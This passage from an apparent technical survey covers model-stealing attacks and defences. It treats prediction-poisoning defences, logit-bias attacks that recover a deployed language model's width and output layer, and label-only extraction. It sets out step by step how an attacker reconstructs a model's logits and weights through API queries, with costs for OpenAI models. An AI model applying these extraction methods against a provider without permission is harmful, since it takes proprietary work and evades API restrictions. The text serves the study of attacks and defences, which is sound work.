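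A defence that alters the scores but never changes the top class cannot protect the model better than returning labels alone. An attacker can read the top class from each answer and discard the numbers, which leaves the same training set that a label-only API would have supplied. Every attack that works on labels therefore works here with the same number of queries. The defence may still hinder an attacker who relies on the scores.

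The same limit applies to top-k scores and, except in near ties, to rounding. Probabilities of 0.502 and 0.498 both round to 0.50, which hides which class is more likely unless the API also returns the label.

Orekondy and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' reverse sigmoid defence on six image data sets. On all six, it reduced the accuracy of copies trained on the altered scores by at least 20%. Attackers of a CIFAR-10 classifier recovered most of the lost accuracy by training on the top class alone. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, also tested the defence and found it only marginally better than none.

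How much protection the limit leaves depends on the task. Orekondy and colleagues measured this with the Knockoff Nets attack, using 50,000 queries. When the attack received labels instead of full probability vectors, the copy's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 78.7% on CIFAR-10, but by 23.4 points from 65.1% on 200 bird species. A defence that preserves labels can therefore do almost nothing for the CIFAR-10 model, while for the bird classifier a provider could get the full benefit of such a defence by withholding the scores.

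### Misdirecting the copy's training

A provider that wants more protection than label-only responses give has to return some wrong labels. The main defence in *Prediction Poisoning*, which Orekondy and colleagues call MAD (maximizing angular deviation), can do this, although it mainly aims to disrupt the copy's gradient descent. For each query, it picks the answer that pushes the copy's weights furthest from the direction they should take.

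Let y be the target's real probability vector. Training on it moves the copy's weights in the direction

u = Gᵀy

where G is a table with one row per class, and each row gives the direction that most increases the logarithm of that class's probability. If the API returns a different vector ỹ, the direction becomes Gᵀỹ. The defence maximizes the angle between the two directions, on condition that ỹ is a valid probability vector and

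Σᵢ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

The number ε limits the total change and can range from 0 (no change) to 2 (the largest possible change). The defence follows four steps for each query.

1. The target computes its real vector.
2. The provider estimates G. It can't see the attacker's copy, so it uses a network of its own as a stand-in. An untrained network with random weights worked best.
3. For each class, the provider calculates how the weights would move if the answer gave that class all the probability. It picks the class that produces the largest angle.
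4. It mixes the real vector with the one-class vector, giving the second as much weight as the budget allows, and returns the result.

Suppose the real vector is (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and the copy currently predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For simplicity, consider only the change in the copy's three logits, which is proportional to the returned vector minus the prediction. The correct change is (0.20, −0.02, −0.18). Giving all the probability to class 1, 2 or 3 would turn this direction by 31, 109 or 153 degrees, so the defence uses class 3, which turns it the most.

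| Budget ε | Returned vector | Change in the copy's logits | Angle from the correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | (0.20, −0.02, −0.18) | 0° |
| 0.5 | (0.52, 0.21, 0.27) | (0.02, −0.09, 0.07) | 102° |
| 1.0 | (0.34, 0.14, 0.52) | (−0.16, −0.16, 0.32) | 144° |

With a budget of 0.5, the copy raises the logit for class 3 when it should lower it. But class 1 still has the highest score, so an attacker who trains only on labels is unaffected. With a budget of 1.0, the label is also wrong, so an honest customer would get the wrong answer too.

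The angles are usually smaller in real networks. On CIFAR-10, they averaged about 25 degrees at budgets that kept the target's accuracy within 10% of its original value, even though the defence had the copy's exact weights in this test. A deflection of that size slows the copy's training but does not reverse it. Orekondy and colleagues still greatly reduced the copy's accuracy in attacks that used 50,000 queries.

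| Target | Attack | Copy's accuracy without defence | With MAD | Loss in the target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Altered images (JB-top3) | 87.3% | 35.7% | Under 1 point |
| MNIST digits | Knockoff Nets | 99.1% | 69.8% | Under 1 point |
| 200 bird species | Knockoff Nets | 65.1% | 41.9% | 2 points |

They then tested ways around their own defence. Repeating queries, cropping and flipping the images, and changing the copy's architecture or training algorithm did not defeat it. Discarding the probabilities and training on labels worked best. This restored up to 100% of the copy's original accuracy against a version of MAD that always preserved the top class, but left the copy nine percentage points worse against ordinary MAD. Attackers can also train a separate model to undo perturbations before using the scores.

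The remaining nine points probably come from labels that change more often for attackers than for customers. With a budget of 0.99, a certain answer of (1, 0, 0) can become (0.505, 0.495, 0), which still ranks the right class first. The same budget can change the top class of a less certain answer. The attacker's images came from other data sets, so the target's answers were probably less certain for them than for images a customer would send.

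The same example shows a problem that the accuracy figures don't measure. A customer may receive a score of 0.505 for an input that the target classifies with certainty. An application that acts only on answers above 0.9 would reject it, and a hospital or bank that used the score to estimate risk would be badly misled. MAD also slows responses because it needs a separate gradient calculation for every class. It raised the average response time from 1.9 to 8.6 milliseconds for the ten-class CIFAR-10 model, and from 4.9 to 816 milliseconds for a model with 256 classes.

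*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) extends the idea with a method called gradient redirection, which steers the copy's training in a direction the provider chooses. The paper reports larger changes to the gradient than MAD produces. The provider can also use the method to insert a watermark, a hidden behavior that helps identify a stolen copy.

### False answers to unfamiliar inputs

MAD changes the answer to every query, including those from honest customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi try to spare these customers with Adaptive Misinformation, a defence that alters only the answers to inputs unlike the target's training data. It uses the target's highest probability to measure how familiar an input is. To make this measure more reliable, they also train the target to give every class about the same probability on a collection of unrelated images.

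If the highest probability, y_max, is above a threshold τ, the API returns the real vector f(x). If it is below, the API returns a vector f̂(x) from another network, which they trained to give wrong answers. A formula blends the two near the threshold:

answer = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the change very sudden. With a threshold of 0.90, the false vector gets a weight of about 0.00005 when the highest probability is 0.91 and about 0.99995 when it is 0.89.

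Adaptive Misinformation reportedly reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering the target's by less than 0.5%. In the most striking comparison with MAD, on a set of 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached 63.6% accuracy against MAD and only 14.3% against Adaptive Misinformation. However, both defences had reduced the target's accuracy for honest customers from 98.2% to about 91%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute the difference to MAD's mixing of the real vector with a false one, which still reveals something about the original. On digits and flowers, the copy stayed close to 50% accurate under MAD even at settings that reduced the target's accuracy to zero. Adaptive Misinformation uses a false vector from a separate network, which has no such connection to the target's real answer. Its advantage was smaller against the attack that alters a few starting images. When that attacker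 trained on labels, Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as MAD or slightly better.

The average loss in accuracy doesn't show how unevenly the loss affects customers. Those with clear, typical inputs get the same answers as before, while someone who submits an unusual but legitimate image may get an answer that the provider designed to be wrong. That person could normally take low confidence as a reason to be careful. But an attacker could also use it to decide which answers to discard, so Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the scores until true and false answers show the same range of confidence, which also keeps honest customers from telling them apart.

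The defence also depends on the attacker lacking suitable data, as Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge. An attacker with photographs like those the target was trained on would receive mostly true answers.

### Training a model that is hard to copy

Cheng and colleagues regard that condition as increasingly unrealistic, because large models learn from broad public data that attackers can collect too. Their defence, MISLEADER, therefore does not try to separate suspicious queries from ordinary ones. It replaces the target with new models trained to give useful answers that are hard to learn from. Each new model d minimizes

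E₍ₓ from P₎ [ L(target(x), d(x)) ] − λ E₍ₓ from P̃₎ [ L(copy(x), d(x)) ]

P is the distribution of the provider's training images, and P̃ consists of altered versions of those images, which stand in for an attacker's queries. The first term keeps d close to the target, while the second increases the difference between d and a simulated copy. λ sets their balance.

In each round of training, the provider trains the simulated copy for several steps to match d's answers on cropped, distorted or recolored images. It then trains d for one step to move closer to the target and the correct labels but further from the copy. The provider repeats this process with several architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues expect that this mixture will be harder to imitate with a single network and that averaging will give customers more stable answers. The provider has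 to run several models for each query.

Cheng and colleagues report experimental evidence that MISLEADER's answers remain useful and make the model harder to copy. The limit on label-preserving defences still applies wherever the new models keep the target's top class, although MISLEADER does not require them to. In those cases, an attacker who trains on labels receives the same information as from an undefended label-only API.

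Without a test for unfamiliar inputs, it is also harder for a provider to restrict wrong labels to attackers. If an attacker's images resemble those of ordinary customers, both groups will receive wrong labels about equally often. The provider can therefore return only a few wrong labels, which may not make the copy much worse, since copies reproduce a target's mistakes far less reliably than its correct answers.

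## Log-probabilities from language models

Reporting log-probabilities for only a few tokens once did little to protect language models, because OpenAI and Google also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. An attacker could combine the two features to reconstruct the score of every token, then calculate the model's last layer from a few thousand complete score vectors.

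### Why the logits reveal the last layer

Before choosing a token, a language model reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, which has one row per token:

z = W·g

Here g is the hidden state, z is the list of logits, and h is the model's width, or hidden dimension, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so all 32,000 logits for a prompt depend on just 4,096 numbers.

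For example, in a toy model with a four-token vocabulary and a width of 2, three prompts produce the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. The third prompt's logits are the first prompt's minus the second's, and any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, so the attacker can infer that the width is 2.

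The same two columns determine W up to an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Placed side by side, they equal W multiplied by the matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. The attacker knows this product but not the hidden states.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, state these facts as two lemmas. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are the logit vectors for n prompts. Its rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. The first lemma is

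h ≥ rank(Q)

with equality if W and the matrix of hidden states both have rank h, which normally requires at least h prompts. The second lemma concerns W itself. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, writes Q as U·Σ·Vᵀ, and the lemma shows that

U·Σ = W·G

for some unknown h × h matrix G. It also shows that nobody can recover W exactly from the outputs of a transformer with residual connections, in which each layer adds its result to a running hidden state. One could rotate the hidden state throughout the earlier layers and reverse the rotation in W, and every output would stay the same.

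In practice, rounding errors keep the extra columns from being exact combinations of the others, so the attacker can't count independent columns. Instead, the attacker uses the numbers on the diagonal of Σ, called singular values, each of which measures how much the logit vectors vary in one direction. The first h are large and the rest, which come from rounding, are tiny, so the attacker finds h by looking for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on open models, whose true widths and weights they could check.

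| Model | True width | Measured width | Typical error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column gives the root-mean-square error for the best-fitting G. Random weights would give an error of about 2 × 10⁻². The method missed 11 of GPT-2 Small's dimensions because the hidden state varies so little in about a dozen directions that rounding hides the variation.

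This attack doesn't need the tiny input changes or high-precision scores that the attacks on ReLU networks need. Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights in 16, 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same width each time from the same number of queries.

### How a logit bias exposes every token's score

The log-probability of token i is

yᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An API that returns the top five scores normally hides this value for an unlikely token. But a customer who adds a large bias B to the token's logit can push it into the top five. The bias also changes the sum in the formula, but that sum is the same for every token in the answer, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. If R is the token that was most likely without the bias, then

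zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Suppose R has a logit of 5 and token i has a logit of −6, which gives i a probability of about 0.00001. Adding a bias of 12 to token i raises its logit to 6, and the API might then return log-probabilities of −0.48 for i and −1.48 for R. The difference is 1, and subtracting the bias gives −11, the difference between the two original logits.

Each query can return the log-probabilities of four new tokens along with R, so 25,000 queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000. The result is the full logit vector, except for an unknown constant added to every entry. Subtracting the vector's average from each entry removes the constant, and the resulting vectors still span at most h dimensions.

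Carlini and colleagues showed that much tighter restrictions would not prevent the attack. Suppose the API returns only the top token's log-probability and accepts only a bias of −1. Applying that bias to token t shifts a little probability to the top token, whose log-probability rises from y to y′, and

pₜ = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

If t has a probability of 0.01, the top token's log-probability rises by about 0.0063. If t has a probability of 0.00001, the rise is only 0.0000063, so rounding makes this method imprecise for unlikely tokens.

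An attacker can still use binary search when an API accepts a bias but returns no scores. In the earlier example, the model chooses token i once its bias exceeds 11, and the attacker can find that threshold by trying different biases. Biasing many tokens at once is faster, because the attacker then learns from each answer that the chosen token's biased logit is at least as high as all the others. OpenAI's API accepted biases for up to 300 tokens per query.

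| Scores returned | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | Compare four tokens with R | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five | Solve for all five tokens | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top one | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| None | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| None | Search over many tokens | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| None | Improved search over many tokens | 18.0 | 3.7 |

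To find a width of 2,048, an attacker needs the logits of about 2,048 tokens for each of about 2,048 prompts, or 4.2 million logits. Collecting them takes about 1 million queries with the top five log-probabilities, and about 15.5 million with the best method that works without log-probabilities. An API that withholds log-probabilities but still accepts a logit bias makes the attack take about 15 times as many queries, but does not stop it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that no method without log-probabilities could do much better than theirs, since a single token carries only a few bits.

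Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding when the bias is added can reveal even the missing constant. They recovered a small model's output layer, up to an unknown transformation, from its output tokens alone.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five measured widths were exactly right.

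| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, with errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. They published the widths of the first three models because OpenAI had retired those models. They kept the GPT-3.5 widths secret at OpenAI's request.

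Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and exploited it in another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. From nearly 6,000 score vectors, they measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and any corrupted answers would have raised the measurement. Most known transformers of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo used a similar number for each token. This parameter count is also a guess, and it depends on the guessed width. Carlini and colleagues withheld their widths, so those can't settle the question.

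Finlayson and colleagues also found a way to get complete score vectors with fewer queries. Once an attacker has h independent vectors, every later one is a combination of them, so h of its entries are enough to calculate the rest. For a model with a width h of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this reduces the number of queries needed for a new vector from about 20,000 to about 800.

Cheaper vectors could help someone train a copy on the target's full probabilities, but each vector covers only one token position, so a single 300-token answer would still take about 240,000 queries. Recovering the last layer takes only a few thousand vectors in total, so it was affordable even though large-scale distillation on complete vectors was too expensive.

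### One layer is not a working copy

LLaMA 7B's last layer contains about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the model, and is useless without the hidden states that the earlier layers compute. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from stealing the layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack deeper, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. They considered the result important mainly because nobody had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer before.

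Since then, researchers have recovered parts of inner layers, but only with access that an ordinary API does not provide. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked a feed-forward block, the part of each transformer layer that processes every position separately, in small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They used 8,193 queries to measure how the slopes of the block's outputs changed with its inputs, and recovered the directions of its hidden units' weights from these changes. The average alignment with the true directions was above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They then fitted the block's remaining weights and put the copied block into the original model, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

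However, their attacker can feed any numbers directly into the block and read its raw output. A customer of a language-model API can send only tokens, and sees the effect of the block's output only after all the later layers have processed it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) also queries a single block and does not try to infer that block's output from a complete model's answers.

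*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover the parameters of a single attention head, and extends the method to a one-layer transformer, given a method for recovering its feed-forward part. But it also proves that with several heads, which large language models typically have in every layer, different parameters can produce the same function, so an attacker cannot in general use queries to tell them apart.

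Other theoretical work aims to reproduce the target's outputs without recovering its weights. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for copying a simplified class of language models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the guarantee to models whose logits have approximately low rank, which it presents as a reasonable approximation of modern language models. The algorithm needs access to logits, and although the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, they could still cost far too much.

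### Auditing a model through its scores

Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as useful to customers. Each model's score vectors lie in their own h-dimensional subspace, which works like a signature. In a test on Pythia 70M, a score vector from one training checkpoint lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in the subspaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer could therefore check which model an API was running and whether the provider had changed it.

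| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| New logits, same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Small, low-rank change in the subspace | A LoRA update |
| New subspace | Full fine-tuning |

A hidden prompt is text that the provider adds to every customer's input. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds a compact correction to the weights. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for LoRA updates to future work. An auditor could also use a signature to catch a company selling access to an open model in breach of the model's license. But the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch would not prove the company innocent.

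These signatures are also easy to forge, because anyone who has collected enough score vectors to know the subspace can invent new vectors that lie in it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore proposed a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Nearly all current language models normalize the hidden state just before the last layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, so every genuine score vector lies on the ellipse's surface.

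For a model with a width of 4,096, learning the ellipse takes about 8.4 million vectors, compared with about 4,096 for the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's prices in September 2025. Extrapolating from much smaller cases, they estimated that their implementation would then need thousands of years to calculate the ellipse of a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They succeeded in calculating the ellipse of a model with one million parameters.

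The high cost also protects the last layer, since an attacker would need the ellipse to narrow the unknown matrix G down to a rotation or reflection. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers could share their ellipses with a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful output. This would work only if the API returned log-probabilities.

### What providers changed

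In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers did not need to change their APIs, because a competitor could not use the width of someone else's model to build a better one, and customers would trust providers more if they could detect unannounced updates. They acknowledged that cheaper score vectors would also help people copy models, but considered that threat already known.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the reported top log-probabilities. This blocked the cheaper method, which relied on those biased values, but not the search that uses only the chosen token. OpenAI had already closed a related gap in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting log-probabilities for every token of their own prompt.

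Outside researchers disagree about how many commercial providers now return log-probabilities. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major provider that still gave access to them, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. They also said that OpenAI's logit bias still let customers find the log-probability of any token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, say that most commercial providers return the log-probability of each generated token but no longer accept a logit bias. Both groups agree that access is much narrower than it was in early 2024.

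Removing the logit bias is the most effective defense, but honest customers use the bias to block unwanted words, force answers into a required format and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), for example, adapts a closed model by learning which tokens to promote and which to suppress. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve only the ability to block words, or refusing queries that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities.

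They also considered adding noise to the logits. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues tested several kinds of noise in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) and found that the simplest fail. Averaging removes random noise that is redrawn for each query, as it does with classifiers, and noise that is the same for every prompt cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another. Multiplying each logit by a random factor made the model's text much worse without hiding the width.

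Boyle and colleagues instead use a secret key to calculate the noise from the hidden state, so the noise differs between prompts but stays the same when a prompt is repeated. Before adding the noise, they widen the gaps between logits to help preserve the token order. They report that this method resisted every attack they tried and kept text quality high.

Ellis and colleagues estimate a model's width without a logit bias, using an API that returns only the log-probability of the token it has just generated. They send each prompt many times at a temperature of 2, so that the model often picks a different token. The prompts mix unusual scripts, emoji and mathematical symbols, which makes the model spread its probability over many tokens. They then keep the tokens that appeared under every prompt, arrange their log-probabilities in a matrix and examine its singular values as before.

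On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with billions of parameters, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million. Carlini and colleagues had found the exact widths of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models for $800 or less each, so the restrictions have made width estimates far more expensive and less accurate.

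Ellis and colleagues also measured how long each model took to produce its first token. They used this time and the estimated width to estimate the number of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. API users could still measure response times even if a provider withheld every score.

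## Returning only the label

The simplest response to attacks that exploit scores is to stop returning them. A label-only API returns just the predicted class, such as "cat" or "spam". No defence that leaves the top class unchanged can protect a model better than this, so any attack that works with labels alone also works against those defences. Attackers can still copy simple models from labels alone, though they need many more queries. For image classifiers, the loss in the copy's accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

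### Finding the boundary by binary search

A linear two-class model gives the positive label when w·x + b is above zero. One label therefore reveals only which side of the decision boundary an input lies on, at most one bit of information. An attacker with one input on each side can find a point on the boundary between them by binary search. Twenty labels locate that point to within about a millionth of the distance between the two inputs.

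For a linear model with d inputs, d boundary points determine the boundary unless they are specially aligned, just as two points determine a line. At 20 labels per point, a model with 100 inputs therefore takes about 2,000 labels, compared with 101 queries if the API returns exact probabilities. A better search could not use many fewer labels at this precision, because a hundred 20-bit numbers contain 2,000 bits and each label supplies at most one bit.

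*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a version of this search that recovers the weights one at a time. The two-input model with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5 shows how it works. Solving that model took three queries when the API returned probabilities.

1. The attacker starts with a positive and a negative input and changes the features of one, one at a time, to match the other until the label flips. Here (0, 0) is positive and (0, 1) is negative, so raising x₂ lowers the total. The attacker sets the weight of x₂ to −1, which fixes the scale for all the others.
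2. A binary search on x₂ finds the boundary at (0, 0.5), so the bias is 0.5 on this scale.
3. The attacker raises x₂ by one more unit, to (0, 1.5), where the total must be −1.
4. From there, the attacker raises x₁ until the label flips, which happens at 0.5. The weight of x₁ is therefore 1/0.5, or 2.

With more inputs, the attacker repeats the last step for each remaining feature.

The result matches the true weights only because the true weight of x₂ happens to be −1. A model with weights (20, −10) and a bias of 5 gives the same label on every input, so the attacker would recover the same numbers from it. But for (0, 0), the target returns a probability of 0.62 and this model returns 0.993. Labels determine a linear model's weights only up to scale, so they don't reveal its probabilities. An attacker who wants probabilities can choose a scale that fits some examples with known outcomes,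 but the resulting probabilities may differ from the target's.

Lowd and Meek studied how spammers evade filters, which doesn't require a full copy of the filter. Their search needs features that can take intermediate values, but many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so there is no midpoint to query. They prove that for linear filters of this kind, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. But if every change to the message counts equally, their algorithm can still find a version that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of queries.

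### Training on labels

Tramèr and colleagues tested Lowd and Meek's search on the logistic regression models they had already copied using probability scores. The search needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as equation solving.

They also tried training a copy on the labels, choosing the queries in three ways. One method drew inputs at random, and another used line searches to find inputs near the target's boundary. The third used active learning, picking in each round the inputs that the current copy classified with the least confidence. This adaptive method needed 827 queries on average to match the target on more than 99% of inputs. With few queries, it beat Lowd and Meek's search, which was more efficient once the attacker had enough queries to run a line search for every feature.

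Adaptive training also worked when the service converted the inputs before they reached the model, for example by turning the category "married" into a set of zeros and ones. Lowd and Meek's search fails in that case because the attacker can't vary the converted inputs smoothly. The search also doesn't apply to models with more than two classes.

For multi-class softmax models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 100 queries per parameter to get above 99.9% agreement. They used 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as equation solving needed. The largest attack, on a model of handwritten digits, took 65,000 queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, removing the scores would have raised the cost of that attack from about 7 cents to $6.50. At a tenth of a second per query, it would have raised the time from about a minute to almost two hours. Those increases would hardly deter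 an attacker who wanted to get past a fraud detector.

Small neural networks were somewhat harder to copy. With an average of 108,200 queries, or 100 per parameter, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. When the API returned scores, five queries per parameter gave 99.96% agreement on one such network. Searching for inputs near the decision boundary gave little advantage over choosing them at random. Tramèr and colleagues thought a larger query budget might improve the copies, but doubted that the attacker would then save money over paying for predictions as an ordinary customer.

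Some models don't produce probabilities. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, normally return only a class. Tramèr and colleagues copied versions with curved boundaries to over 99% accuracy using about 2,050 labels on average.

### The same attack with scores and with labels

For larger networks, the best way to measure the value of scores is to run the same attack twice, once with scores and once with only labels. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this on seven sets of images in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*. For each set, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 200,000 pictures from prompts that named a class, such as a photo of a church. They trained a ResNet-18 copy on these pictures without querying the target, a ResNet-34. They then sent some of the pictures to the target and continued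 training the copy on its answers.

| Image set | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy trained on scores | Copy trained on labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 88.8% | 81.5% | 7.3 |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.3% | 83.9% | 70.0% | 13.9 |
| ImageFruit | 130 | 78.5% | 70.8% | 62.4% | 8.4 |
| ImageYellow | 50 | 90.8% | 82.4% | 64.1% | 18.3 |
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.5% | 83.6% | 73.6% | 10.0 |
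| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 60.5% | 11.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.6% | 58.5% | 46.0% | 12.5 |

The scores helped in every case, but the CIFAR-10 copy was already 80.6% accurate before its first query to the target. Adding 5,000 labels raised its accuracy by about one point, while 5,000 probability vectors raised it by about eight. Even 200,000 labels brought the copy only to 87.9%, slightly below what it reached with 5,000 vectors. The paper's text once gives 87% for 5,000 labels, but the 81.5% in its table is more plausible because the paper also reports 84.2% for 10,000 labels.

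How the attack chooses images probably explains why labels helped so little. If an image comes from a prompt for a cat, the target will usually label it "cat", which the attacker already expected. Suppose the target's label matches the prompt 90% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the remaining nine classes. Each label then carries about 0.8 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten classes were equally likely. The probabilities still give the attacker new information, such as how much this particular cat looks like a dog.

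The results with the smallest budgets are less convincing evidence of how much scores help. It would be surprising if 30 probability vectors improved a copy by ten points more than 30 labels did, when the difference with 5,000 was only seven points on CIFAR-10, so the two versions of the attack may have differed in some other way. Shi and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than fidelity, so the table doesn't show how often the copies repeated the target's mistakes.

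The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* includes a test in which a copy trained on labels was more accurate than one trained on probability vectors. The target classified medical images with 85.7% accuracy. The attacker queried it with two other image collections, one of everyday objects and one of a different kind of medical image. The survey's table gives the copy's accuracy as 34.7% with probability vectors and 36.3% with labels, while its text gives 37.1% and 40.2%. The table is probably right, because the survey uses the 36.3% copy as the starting point for its next experiment. The labels' lead is at most about three points in either version, and the survey doesn't report repeated runs. Both copies were also very poor. The result is better evidence that scores add little when the queries are unsuitable than that labels are better for training.

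The survey also compares attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the queries were images from an unrelated public collection, a copy trained in the ordinary way reached 87.3% accuracy with scores and 83.5% with only labels. Copies trained with more elaborate methods were 1.7 to 3.3 points less accurate without the scores. When the queries were made by altering a small set of starting images, the copy's accuracy was 75.5% with scores and 62.6% with only labels.

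*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the better-known attacks designed for labels, which uses a generator to create its queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports that the attack produced a 91.2% accurate copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.6% accurate. But this figure appears in a table of soft-label results, so it may not show what the attack achieves with labels alone. When Shi and colleagues limited the attack to 5,000 queries, too few to train its generator, its copies were about 11% accurate, close to random guessing, whether it received scores or only labels.

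### When the scores matter

The gap varies widely even on a single data set. On CIFAR-10, removing the scores lowered the copy's performance by 0.2 points in the Knockoff Nets test by Orekondy and colleagues, 3.8 and 13.0 points in the survey's comparisons, and 7.3 points in the diffusion-based attack. A provider therefore can't use the number of classes alone to predict how much removing scores will help.

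The gap seems to depend largely on how easily the attacker could have guessed the labels. Altered versions of one image usually keep the same label, and images generated from a prompt usually get the label named in the prompt. In both cases, many of the returned labels are predictable, but the scores still vary from image to image. Labels for varied photographs are harder to predict, and 50,000 of them can reveal a ten-class model's decision boundaries in considerable detail.

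The number of classes still matters, which helps explain why the loss in the Knockoff Nets test was much larger, at 23.4 points, for the classifier of 200 bird species. A label gives no information about the several other species that look almost the same. Also, 50,000 queries provide only 250 labels per species on average.

Scores add least when the target is overconfident, and perhaps also when the queries are unlike its training data, as in the medical test.

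### Recovering a ReLU network from its boundary

Training on labels gives only an approximate copy. Recovering the actual weights of a ReLU network from labels looks much harder, because score-based attacks rely on finding points where the slope of the output changes suddenly. At most of these points, the label is the same on both sides, such as "dog", so an attacker who sees only labels can't detect the change. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, which in a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off.

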